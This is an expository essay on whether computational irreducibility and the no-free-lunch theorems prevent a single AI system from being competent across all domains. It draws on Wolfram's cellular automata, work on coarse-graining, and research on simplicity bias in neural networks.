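# Does computational irreducibility stop one AI system from being good at everything?

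## The argument and what it needs to be true

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than running it step by step. It is computationally reducible if some question about it can be answered with much less work than that. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who founded the software company Wolfram Research, named irreducibility and has written about it since the 1980s. He mainly uses it to mark a limit of science. He argues that for many systems, even a scientist who knows the rules exactly can learn the outcome only by following them.

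People have since used the idea in debates about artificial intelligence to argue that if hard problems have few quick methods, and each method works only in its own field, then perhaps no single AI system can be good at everything. The success of general-purpose learning counts against this argument. Much the same training procedures work on text, images and sound, which suggests that the world has broad structure for one system to exploit.

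### Shortcuts, and processes without them

The orbit of a planet is the textbook example of a process with a shortcut. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), counts the formula for a single idealised planet circling a star among the early triumphs of theoretical science. The formula gives the planet's position a thousand years from now without computing the motion in between. Wolfram takes his contrasting case from cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change in steps. A fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and its neighbours' colours. He prints three of these automata side by side. Two settle into repetition, so a reader can work out a row far down the page without drawing the rows above it. The third appears to be irreducible, meaning that one has to compute all the earlier rows to learn its thousandth.

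In *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), the philosopher of science Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi uses a growing population of bacteria to show how much work a shortcut can save. The population starts with one bacterium, every bacterium divides in two each generation, and none die. To find the population after n generations, a program that adds the new bacteria one at a time performs 2^n − 1 additions. One that doubles a running total needs n doublings, and one that computes 2^n by repeated squaring needs a number of steps that grows only as the logarithm of n. For 32 generations, that means about 4.3 billion additions, 32 doublings or five squarings.

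A shortcut is a method that answers a class of questions with far less computation than simulation or exhaustive search. Small savings do not count. According to the online text of the book at Wolfram Science, one can nominally speed up any system by writing a rule that performs several of its steps at once, but the new rule is more complicated.

Wolfram explains the lack of shortcuts by his Principle of Computational Equivalence, under which almost every process that is not obviously simple carries out computations of the same, maximal sophistication. MathWorld's *Principle of Computational Equivalence* gives the human brain and the weather as examples: both can in principle compute whatever a computer can. A forecaster, human or machine, is therefore no more powerful a computer than the thing it forecasts, and has no general way to compute that thing's behaviour faster than it happens.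 According to Wolfram, practically all behaviour is irreducible except repetitive or nested behaviour, which is always reducible.

The principle is a conjecture. Wolfram Science's *The Principle of Computational Equivalence* introduces it as a "bold hypothesis", and Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram neither formally proves irreducibility nor makes clear what counts as a step of computation. He also argues that a proof would rule out prediction only by the highest standards, which require it to work for every case, over unlimited time or with unlimited precision. No single "Grand Algorithm of Everything" could then predict the outcome of every process from every starting point, but there could still be many separate methods that each predict a broad range of cases well enough for a working scientist.

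Partial methods of this kind exploit what Wolfram calls pockets of computational reducibility, aspects of an otherwise irreducible system that do have a shortcut. His 2002 book already gives an example, the pattern that grows from the automaton he numbers rule 30. The colour of a particular cell is hard to compute, but a short test described in Wolfram Science shows whether the cell has any chance of not being white, by checking whether it lies outside the triangle in the middle. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram claims that every system that is irreducible overall contains infinitely many such pockets, and that science mostly works inside them. Infinitely many pockets could still be of little use, since the white margin of rule 30 counts as one. Wolfram grants that it is unclear at the outset how much the pockets will matter for things people care about.

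### The argument in five steps

In the argument against a universally capable system, a domain is a family of problems that people pose and score in the same way, such as chess positions or protein structures.

1. Many of the processes that matter are computationally irreducible.
2. Nobody can afford to run them all step by step, so competence in a domain depends on having shortcuts.
3. Shortcuts are specific to their domains, so that having one tells you little about the next. (This is the localisation claim.)
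4. A finite agent can find or hold only some of the shortcuts.
5. Therefore no single agent is good at everything.

Wolfram's writings supply the first two steps and part of the third. But he draws a different conclusion in *Can AI Solve Science?*, that AI will never completely "solve science". This limit applies to human scientists and to any team of machines as much as to one machine.

Irreducibility limits specialists and generalists equally. If the thousandth row of an automaton cannot be computed without the rows before it, even a machine built for that automaton alone has to compute them, so a generalist is at no disadvantage. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a related argument, that artificial general intelligence is impossible because its builders would have to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. If that is right, a specialist machine fails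 on those systems too. An argument that several systems can do what one cannot therefore has to rely on the localisation claim and on the limits of a finite agent.

If there are infinitely many pockets of reducibility, those limits are trivially real, because one agent can hold only a vanishing share of the pockets. The same is true of any finite collection of specialists, and of all of human science. The contrast between one system and many therefore matters only for a finite list of domains, where it depends on how long the list is and how many resources each domain requires.

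### What "good at everything" can mean

On the strictest reading, a system is good at everything only if no other system beats it in any domain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on possible routes from human-level to superhuman AI, gives a reason to think no learner can meet this standard. It discusses AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that treats every computable hypothesis about its surroundings as possible, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected reward. No agent does better on average across all computable environments, weighted in the same way. But another agent may do better in a particular environment, and a more specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is also incomputable, so nobody can build it exactly. If the theoretical optimum is not the best everywhere, it is unsurprising that real systems aren't either.

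A milder reading asks only for adequate performance in every domain, so the answer depends heavily on which domains are listed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) presents a dilemma. An unrestricted class of tasks includes some that no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. If the class is restricted enough for a system to succeed at every task, it is a bounded domain, and the claim of universal success gets all its content from the restriction. The second half seems too harsh, because a restricted list can still be very long. *From AGI to ASI* uses such a list when it defines superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all domains of human interest and activity. A machine that performed adequately across that list would satisfy most people who ask whether one system can do everything.

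On the most lenient reading, a system is good at everything if it can learn to be adequate in any domain on the list, given time and data. A system could meet this standard today while knowing nothing about proteins or contract law.

"System" is also ambiguous. It may mean a learning algorithm (the training procedure), a trained network (the set of weights, or adjustable numbers, that the procedure produces), or a network together with the tools and programs it can call or write. *From AGI to ASI* distinguishes the first two when it compares AIXI with large language models (LLMs), the networks trained on text behind products such as ChatGPT. It says AIXI should be compared with an LLM's architecture and training algorithm, not with a trained model. The localisation claim can hold for networks and fail for algorithms. Suppose the same procedure trained one network on chess and another on proteins,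 and each is useless at the other's task. The two networks then have no shortcuts in common, even though the same procedure found both sets.

A whole AI system can do things that its neural network cannot do alone. In the livestream *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025), Wolfram remarks that people do not manage to run code in their brains and LLMs do not either, but that both can use something external that does. He adds that fields such as medicine, law and teaching need a "harness", his term for complicated software around the model. Irreducible work takes just as many steps when it is handed to a tool. But using a tool somewhat weakens the second step of the argument, because a system may be competent at an irreducible problem simply because it has the resources to run the computation.

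### Who holds what

Wolfram's position on the localisation claim is mixed. He argues for it in *Can AI Solve Science?*, where he writes that there are no "model-less models" because the design of any network commits it to assumptions about its data, which machine learning researchers call its inductive bias. He concludes that different kinds of network will readily capture different kinds of reducibility, and supports this with small networks he trained himself.

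Wolfram leans the other way a year later, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025). He notes that the type of input, whether images, text or numbers, does not seem to matter much for artificial networks. He expects a bigger brain to hold more pockets of reducibility at once, and he treats abstraction as evidence that the pockets form networks. "Big cats" is a useful concept because there are things to say about tigers and lions together. If pockets connect like this, a learner who finds one learns something about others, contrary to the localisation claim. Wolfram also says that the network of pockets itself becomes complicated and irreducible, and that no finite brain will get to the end of it. That rules out finding every pocket, but it leaves room for a brain that covers every field people currently work in.

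The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to the localisation claim in *Irreducible Detail*. He goes through thermodynamics, finance, cryptography, innovation and ecology, and finds that each contains a mass of detail that no general theory could easily predict. He doubts that there is a general way to break all codes; code-breakers succeed by knowing many specific things about codes. He then extends the argument to intelligence, and says the key to being smart is having many "not-fully-general tools". But he also writes that the human brain uses many of its modules for each task, and a tool that serves many tasks is shared structure even if it does not serve all of them. His conclusion is about the pace of progress. He doubts that a small project could overtake everyone else by discovering one powerful theory of intelligence. A large system that had slowly accumulated the tools would be consistent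 with his view.

The most direct treatment of the question is *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a forum essay by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, which compares two hypotheses. General intelligence is "compact" if some method that is not a composite of narrower ones can solve real-world problems efficiently across domains. It is an "ensemble" if efficiency across domains comes only from combining many narrow methods. The hypotheses differ on transfer, which is how training in one domain affects performance in another. If intelligence is compact, a system that gets better at prediction in one domain should reliably get better in others. If it is an ensemble, the system has to learn each new domain more or less from scratch.

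DragonGod leans towards the ensemble, though with many doubts, mainly because of evidence from the human brain and partly because of the no-free-lunch theorems about methods averaged over all possible problems. Damage to a particular region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart but still able to tell objects apart. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they do better with human faces. As evidence on the other side, the essay reports that in people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille. That would not happen in a brain with permanently fixed specialists, but it could in one that develops its specialists through experience.

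A commenter on the essay described a third kind of agent, besides one that applies a single process to every task and one with a fixed stock of specialised processes. This agent needs specialised processes but makes them as required. The commenter suggested that, for many purposes, the ability to take on tasks outside the existing stock is what matters, and this agent has it. DragonGod replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly about this kind of agent, since the world contains too many sets of problems for a fixed stock to be practical. They still disagreed about improvement. DragonGod thought an agent that gets better at making processes will mostly learn the next domain sooner, without becoming more accurate in all the domains it already knows.

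The same commenter distinguished how much structure a world has from how simple the best method for it is, two ideas the essay had conflated. The commenter's example was a search for high ground. An almost featureless plain with a hundred very tall, sharp spikes has a great deal of structure to exploit, but the searcher has to find each spike and deal with it separately. A broad hill covered in random bumps has less to exploit, and a simple method that models the hill does about as well as anything can. The localisation claim amounts to saying that the real world is mostly like the plain with spikes.

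### A single system with nothing shared

Another reader of DragonGod's essay asked why it should be infeasible to just learn all the domains, especially for an AI that can run in parallel. Some arithmetic gives the question force. The figures are an illustration only and describe no real system. Suppose there are 10,000 domains, and that the shortcuts for one domain take up 1 million parameters, another name for a network's weights. If the domains have nothing in common, a single network needs

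10,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 billion parameters.

If 80% of what each domain requires is common to all of them, the network stores those 800,000 parameters once and adds 200,000 for each domain:

800,000 + (10,000 × 200,000) ≈ 2 billion parameters.

Shared structure makes the network five times smaller, but the larger network is still feasible. *From AGI to ASI* describes designs that reach a trillion parameters with manageable energy and computing needs. A network of that size would hold a million domains with nothing in common, at a million parameters each.

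So a single competent system could still exist even if the localisation claim is entirely true. To rule one out, the argument needs a further limit, most obviously on capacity. If each domain needs a billion parameters instead of a million, the total rises to 10 trillion without sharing and about 2 trillion with it. At that scale, sharing might well determine whether anyone can build the system. How many parameters a domain needs is an empirical question that can't be answered from irreducibility.

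Data could also run short. With no transfer, every domain has to supply all of its own examples, which is easy where a computer can generate them by the million and hard where each one takes a laboratory experiment. A specialist in a hard domain faces the same shortage, so scarce data is a special problem for the generalist only if one developer cannot gather what many developers gather separately. Similarly, 10,000 unrelated searches for shortcuts take the same total effort whether one organisation does them or 10,000 do, so the search becomes a limit when one organisation's resources have to cover them all. Choosing among shortcuts already found should take little effort by comparison. Fourteen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one domain out of 10,000, provided that a problem's domain can be recognised from the problem itself.

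Interference, where adding one ability damages another, would hurt a generalist more than any other limit. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a world where this happens. He rates minds from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and supposes that a mind at 10, 10 and 10 takes as much effort to build as one at 100, 5 and 5. He also supposes that combining a mind at 100, 5 and 5 with one at 5, 100 and 5 in the same brain yields only 21, 21 and 5. In such a world, building specialists makes more sense, even though each ability is achievable on its own. Armstrong made up the numbers to show what a lack of general intelligence could look like, and he remained convinced that general intelligence is possible. He also named ways around the difficulty, including a network of specialists and a system that is very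 good at programming specific sub-programs. Researchers can measure whether abilities interfere this badly by training one network on several domains and comparing it with networks trained on each domain alone.

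## Simple programs with and without shortcuts

Cellular automata give a clean test of the localisation claim because their rules can be written down in full, so a failed prediction can't be blamed on missing facts. In elementary cellular automata, each cell is black or white, and its only neighbours are the cells immediately to its left and right. A cell and its two neighbours can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule sets the cell's next colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. A rule's number is its list of eight next colours read in binary, with black as 1 and white as 0. In 1983 Wolfram sorted the behaviour of such systems into four classes. Class 1 settles into a uniform state, class 2 produces repetitive or nested patterns, class 3 looks random, and class 4 has localised structures that move and collide over a regular background.

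### Rule 90 and its formula

In Rule 90 a cell turns black when exactly one of its two neighbours is black, an operation called exclusive-or. If black is 1 and white is 0, this is the same as adding the two neighbours and taking the remainder after division by 2.

Start with one black cell at position 0 and count positions to the right as positive. Each later cell is the sum, modulo 2, of the two cells diagonally above it. Pascal's triangle grows in the same way with ordinary addition, so Rule 90 draws Pascal's triangle with the odd entries black and the even entries white. An entry in the triangle counts the routes down from the starting cell, where each step moves one place left or right. To reach position x in t steps, a route must take (t + x)/2 of its steps to the right. The colour is therefore

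value(t, x) = C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2,

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from t. The formula holds when t + x is even and x lies between −t and t, and all other cells are white.

Binomial coefficients become very large, but only their parity matters here. Édouard Lucas proved in the nineteenth century that C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in t. For example, t = 5 is 101 in binary. At x = 3, k is 4, or 100. Its only 1 matches a 1 in 101, so C(5, 4) is odd (it equals 5) and the cell is black. At x = 1, k is 3, or 011. Its middle 1 falls where 101 has a 0, so C(5, 3) is even (it equals 10) and the cell is white.

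A million has 20 binary digits, so finding a cell's value at the millionth step takes about 20 digit comparisons. Running the rule to that step would take about 10^12 cell updates.

The formula also extends to other starting rows. Because Rule 90 only adds, the pattern from several black cells is the sum, modulo 2, of the patterns each would produce alone. The result looks random when the starting row is random, and Tabatabaei Ghomi uses Rule 90 as his example of class 3. Looking complicated therefore does not prove that a system is irreducible. Wolfram knows of systems that look complex but are reducible, though he strongly suspects that they are very rare.

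### Rule 30, still without one

In Rule 30, a cell's new colour is the exclusive-or of its left neighbour with "the cell itself or its right neighbour is black". If the three cells, from left to right, are p, q and r, this is p + q + r + qr modulo 2. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, points out that dropping the product qr would leave Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. In Rule 150, the colour at each step in the column next to the centre depends only on whether the step number, written in binary, ends in an even or odd number of zeros. This formula is as easy as Rule 90's. The same approach fails for Rule 30 because the product term makes the effect of one black cell depend on whether another is present, so the patterns from separate cells can't just be added together.

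Nobody has found a comparable formula for Rule 30. Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of the pattern that grows from one black cell. He asked whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes effort at least proportional to n. In October 2026 a project page, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, still listed all three as open. Condrey (2026) made some progress on the first in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proving that no column ever settles on a single colour if the starting row has at least one black cell but only finitely many. The centre column could still end up repeating with any longer period.

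The third question concerns irreducibility most directly, but a "yes" would not rule out a large shortcut. Running Rule 30 for n steps takes about n² cell updates. A method whose effort grew in proportion to n would reach the millionth cell in roughly a million operations instead of 10^12, and such a method is compatible with a "yes". Wolfram does not doubt that some saving below n² is possible, and *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) treats any such saving as already of interest.

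The evidence that no formula exists comes mostly from failed attempts to find a pattern. Wolfram reports that the column does not become periodic in its first billion cells, that the ratio of black to white among them is about 1.0001, and that he found no significant departure from randomness in any statistical test he tried. But such failures can mislead. Until the 1990s, people assumed that nobody could compute the nth digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to do it, although the effort still grows at least in proportion to n.

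One possible shortcut is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n one at a time, starting from the last, and then outputs the colour of the nth cell. Four states are enough for the Rule 150 column. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows, from the first 131,072 cells, that any such machine for Rule 30's centre column needs at least 8,191 states. A table of 8,191 states is still small for a computer, so the result rules out a simple rule based on the digits of n, but not shortcuts in general.

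Parts of the Rule 30 pattern are orderly. According to the Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler page, white triangles line the right side of the pattern, one starting at every second row. To find a triangle's width, one only has to count how often its row number can be halved before it becomes odd. That count also determines the colours in the Rule 150 column. But the order fades towards the middle, and the 54th diagonal in from the right edge repeats only every 4,194,304 rows.

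### What mathematicians have proved

The strongest hardness result concerns Rule 110, a class 4 rule. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure for translating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into such a row. Researchers originally assumed that the simulation took exponential time. If so, a very long run of Rule 110 would represent only a short computation, and we would learn little about computation in general from a fast way to predict Rule 110. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then showed that polynomial time is enough, which means that the number of steps Rule 110 needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps in the original computation.

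It follows that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If many processors working at once could solve a P-complete problem very fast (in time that grows like a power of the logarithm of the input's size), they could solve every problem in P that fast. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. The Rule 90 formula can be computed that fast, because separate processors can work out each starting cell's contribution and then add the results. So if most computer scientists are right, Rule 110 has no similar formula that works for every starting row.

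P-completeness still doesn't imply irreducibility. It doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular starting row, such as a single black cell, or a method that cuts t² updates to t^1.5. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore claims more than has been proved when it infers from Rule 110's universality that computing a cell requires simulating each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". *Explaining Emergence* (2023), by contrast, lists the irreducibility of Rule 110 among the things that "remain to be rigorously demonstrated".

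The definition that *Explaining Emergence* refers to comes from Zwirn and Delahaye's *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011). Roughly, a process is irreducible if every method of finding its nth state has to pass through approximations of all the earlier states. An approximation is something that a very short computation can turn into the state itself. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no computation of the nth state of such a process can be faster than simulating it. The definition is precise, but proving that a given automaton meets it is a separate and harder task. Zwirn's follow-up, *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), cites work by Reisinger and colleagues in which irreducibility seems to depend on how the problem is represented.

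Tabatabaei Ghomi's objection about unlimited time applies here, because definitions of this type compare growth rates, and a slower growth rate guarantees less work only when n is large. In his bacteria example, the work done by a clumsy version of the doubling program grows more slowly than the work done by the program that adds bacteria one at a time, but the clumsy version does more work until about the tenth generation.

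### Wolfram's neural networks

In his 2024 essay, Wolfram tried to find shortcuts by training neural networks. For one cellular automaton, he trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million histories, each 64 cells wide. The network received the top half of a history and had to predict the rest. It got the simple regions basically right, but in complicated regions it was often only "vaguely right". More training helped up to a point, after which further improvement looked unlikely.

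He also trained a network on the three-body problem, in which three masses move under one another's gravity. The network had to produce the whole trajectories in one go from the starting positions and velocities. It did fairly well on simple trajectories and worse as they became more complicated. Wolfram counts its trouble with the complicated ones as further evidence that the three-body problem is full of irreducibility.

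This is weak evidence of irreducibility. The automaton network was about a million times smaller than the trillion-parameter designs that developers now consider, and a small network can miss a regularity that exists. It may not even have needed a shortcut, because it was a convolutional network, which computes each value from a small window of neighbouring values, much as an automaton does. If one or two layers can imitate one step of the rule, 59 layers are roughly enough to run it for several dozen steps. If so, a network that gets the details wrong has failed to learn the rule, which is little evidence about whether the rule has a shortcut. Rule 90, which certainly has a formula, would be a useful control. If the same network also failed on Rule 90, its failures on other rules would not be evidence of irreducibility.

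Depth becomes an obstacle over longer runs, because a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations in sequence. If a process needs more steps than that, training can't overcome the limit. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* raises this concern. The limit applies to a single pass through a network, not to a system that can run code. Researchers have since trained language models on automaton data, mainly to see what else the models learn from it. Much better evidence would come from a large network that learned Rule 90's shortcut from examples but failed on Rule 30 with the same training.

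### Simpler descriptions at a larger scale

All of this assumes that a prediction has to get every cell right, a stricter standard than working scientists need, as Tabatabaei Ghomi argues.

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for less detailed descriptions of automata that still make exact predictions at their own level of detail. They group cells into blocks of N and replace each block with a single coarse cell, whose colour is set by a fixed translation. The translation succeeds only if there is a coarser automaton for which, whatever the starting row, running the original for N steps and then translating gives the same row as translating first and then running the coarse automaton for one step.

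Rule 146, a class 3 rule, becomes Rule 128 when each block of three cells is replaced by one coarse cell that is black only if all three are black. Under Rule 128, a cell is black only if all three cells above it were black. Every black region therefore shrinks from its edges at a constant rate, and anyone can calculate from its width when it will vanish. This coarse description keeps track of the solid black blocks but loses the finer detail. Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, has a more intuitive coarse description. Each black cell is a car that moves right whenever the space ahead is empty, and blocks of two cells become "empty road", "flowing" or "jammed".

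Israeli and Goldenfeld found some translation of this kind for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white swapped. The two physicists suspect that they lacked the computing power to find translations for these. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched larger blocks of up to seven cells for translations into other elementary rules. They left open whether the 16 have any coarse description.

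The figure of 240 overstates how much becomes predictable, because we learn almost nothing from some of the successful translations. For example, Rule 110 translates into Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. The translation picks a block that Rule 110 can never produce, colours it black and colours all others white. The coarse row is then white from the first step on, which shows only that Rule 110 never produces that block. Of the 56 new translations that Song and Grochow list, 32 lead to Rule 0 or its all-black counterpart, Rule 255. Other translations of Rule 110 keep the complexity and merge only some of the possible blocks, for instance reducing 64 to 63. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites the translation from Rule 110 to Rule 0 as evidence that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view. His general point about approximate prediction can hold without that example, which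 Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves describe as trivial.

In a better example, they took a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik, chose suitable values for the unused entries in its rule table, and translated it into a four-colour automaton in which nothing ever changes. This coarse version records three kinds of persistent structure and ignores the rest. A system capable of any computation can therefore have a large-scale description that is trivial to predict and still contains information about the system.

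Israeli and Goldenfeld also explain why such descriptions might be common. The rule table for large blocks is huge, but a short program can generate it by running the original rule, so the table is highly structured for its size. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules translate into a two-colour automaton, compared with only about one in 16 million four-colour automata picked at random. They conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. They have no proof, and their numerical evidence includes blocks that cannot occur, but the pattern persisted when they allowed only translations that colour exactly half of the states black.

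### How far one method reaches

The Rule 90 formula extends to few other rules because it depends on the rule being additive. Israeli and Goldenfeld list eight additive elementary rules, some of them trivial (Rule 204, for example, leaves every cell unchanged). A small correction extends the algebra to the eight rules that give the opposite colours. This covers 16 of the 256 elementary rules, but not Rule 30, even though it differs from the additive Rule 150 by a single term. For exact prediction, the localisation claim describes these programs well.

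In sixteen elementary rules, including Rules 30 and 90, changing a cell's left neighbour always changes the cell's next colour. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that under any of these rules, a random starting row makes the centre cell equally likely to be black or white at every step. Condrey's proof about Rule 30 begins with a lemma that holds for all sixteen. The proof then has to use the "or" in Rule 30, because the final result is false for Rule 90. If Rule 90 starts with one black cell on each side of a white centre, the centre stays white forever.

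The search for coarse descriptions is much more general, because the same procedure works on every rule. With blocks of seven cells, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible translations into two colours. Song and Grochow covered them all on a laptop, for every pair of elementary rules, by building each translation piece by piece and abandoning it at the first contradiction. The results are specific to each rule, and they saw no pattern in which translations succeed. One algorithm therefore finds many separate shortcuts, and it can do so even if the localisation claim is true of the shortcuts themselves.

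Even the search can be faster if its order is tailored to the rule. To translate Rule 162 into Rule 170 with blocks of six cells, Song and Grochow's program needed about 500,000 comparisons when it tried the blocks in one order and 916 million in the reverse order. For Rule 154, with blocks of four, the reverse order was about nine times faster. No single order was always best, but for blocks of up to six cells, every order they tested finished the whole set of rules, with totals within about 20% of one another. Block size had a much larger effect, with each extra cell multiplying the total work by about ten.

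## Theorems about one method for every problem

Song and Grochow found no search order that was fastest for every automaton rule. The physicist David Wolpert proved far more general results of this kind, called the no-free-lunch theorems. In 1996, he showed that every learning method has the same accuracy on cases outside its training data when accuracy is averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally. In 1997, he and William Macready published a similar theorem about search, such as looking for the cheapest of a million designs. Every search method that never tries a candidate twice does equally well when its performance is averaged in the same way.

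The theorems seem to rule out a system that is good at everything, but a lot depends on counting every problem equally.

### Eight functions

If a problem has three inputs, each with a yes/no answer written as 1 or 0, there are 2^3 = 8 possible functions, from 000 to 111. A learner sees the first two answers and has to predict the third.

If the first two answers are 0 and 0, only the functions 000 and 001 fit. Whichever third answer a rule predicts, it is right for one of these functions and wrong for the other. The same happens after each of the other three pairs of answers, so every possible rule is right for exactly four of the eight functions, which is no better than a coin toss on average. In larger cases too, for every function that fits the data and agrees with a prediction about an unseen input, another function fits the data and disagrees with the prediction.

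*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version in which someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and guesses each day, based on the previous days, whether it will be tasty. Each of the 128 possible rules for guessing makes no mistakes in one of the eight possible histories, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. So expecting today to be like yesterday has the same overall record as expecting the opposite.

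Now suppose that functions which change value less often are more common, and that each change halves a function's weight.

| Functions | Changes of value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 111 | 0 | 1 |
| 001, 011, 100, 110 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 010, 101 | 2 | 1/4 |

After 0 and 0, the function 000 has weight 1 and 001 has weight 1/2. Predicting 0 is therefore right with probability

1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

After the answers 0 and 1, the function 011 has weight 1/2 and 010 has weight 1/4, so predicting 1 is right with probability 2/3. The rule "same as the last answer" is now right two thirds of the time, and the opposite rule one third. The first rule still fails on four of the eight functions, but those four now occur less often.

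### When the theorems hold

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the theorem about search. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among its inputs always gives a function in the set. When all the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods do equally well on average, by every measure of performance, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. When the functions are not all equally likely, the same result requires that any two functions that take the same values the same number of times be equally likely. The weights in the table break this condition, because 001 and 010 each contain a single 1 but 001 has twice the weight of 010.

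Few sets of functions meet the condition. Of the 255 sets of yes/no functions on three inputs, only 15 are closed, and on four inputs only 31 of 65,535 are. Realistic problems also tend to fail the condition. For instance, a set is not closed if neighbouring inputs never differ in value by as much as the function's whole range. Where the condition does hold, no search method beats another on average. Finding the single best of a million candidates, for example, takes an average of about 500,000 trials with any method.

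The theorem about learning requires a stricter condition than the theorem about search. For example, the two constant functions 000 and 111 form a closed set. The theorem about search holds for this set because no search method does better than another on either function. The theorem about learning fails because a learner who has seen one answer knows the other two.

Knowing that some problems are more likely than others doesn't tell anyone which method to use. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses this point and says he never meant to claim that real problems are uniformly distributed. A method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on, and an uneven distribution could just as well favour a rival method. His example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several learning methods on held-out data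 and picks the most accurate. Suppose a colleague picks the least accurate instead. Averaged over all possible problems, the two do equally well. Hardly anyone would pick the least accurate method, but according to Wolpert nobody has managed to state formally what assumption about the world justifies picking the most accurate.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert has to justify weighting all functions equally before anyone else has to justify a different assumption. Equal weights assume that learning is impossible, because the next answer is then always fifty-fifty however many examples one has seen. A weaker theorem holds without that assumption. For any method that takes only data as input, there is some situation where it does badly and another method does well. This rules out a learner that is unbeaten everywhere, but it leaves open how often such situations arise.

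They also point out that many standard methods take a model as a second input. The model is the set of candidate explanations the method chooses from. Cross-validation is the same procedure whether the candidates concern proteins or house prices. One general procedure can therefore work in many domains if someone supplies a suitable model for each. If people have to supply the models, much of the competence comes from those people.

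### A common preference for simple explanations

A machine could do without a human to supply a suitable model for each problem if one broad model suited most real problems. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that one broad model does, because real data are strongly biased towards simplicity and neural networks have the same bias.

Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure. At most one string of bits in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. If problems were drawn uniformly, a learner would nearly always face patternless data. To show that real data are different, they used trained networks as compressors. They stored a network in compact form with the information needed to correct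 its errors, and compared the total size with the space the correct answers would take on their own. For most of the data tables they tried, and for two standard image collections, the network saved a great deal of space, which would almost never happen if the answers were uniformly random.

In a second experiment, Goldblum and colleagues tested convolutional networks on data that did not suit their design. These networks are built for photographs, where nearby pixels are related. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column, so neighbouring pixels had no special relation. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of what they had learned accounted for most of their success.

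Language models have a similar bias toward simplicity. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than patternless ones, so the bias is partly present before training.

Goldblum and colleagues also calculated how much data a machine would need to choose its own model. Suppose it picks the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-out examples. With more than 99% probability, the winner's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so choosing among very many models requires relatively few examples, though testing 100 million models would take a lot of computing.

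This is good evidence against the claim that every domain needs its own kind of learner, though public collections probably make the world look more learnable than it is, because people mostly collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern. It is much weaker evidence about whether a shortcut found in one domain works in others. Goldblum and colleagues trained a separate network on each table, and the network for airline delays may have contained nothing useful for predicting clicks. A common preference for simple explanations is only a limited form of shared structure. It helps a learner start in any domain, but doesn't let it reuse what it learned in the last one.

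Simplicity in this sense also has little to do with speed. A few lines of code produce the centre column of Rule 30, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, yet nobody has a formula for it. A learner that prefers short programs would favour the right one, but it would still have to find it and then run it. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot carry out many simple but lengthy algorithms, because they can do only a limited amount of computation in a single pass.

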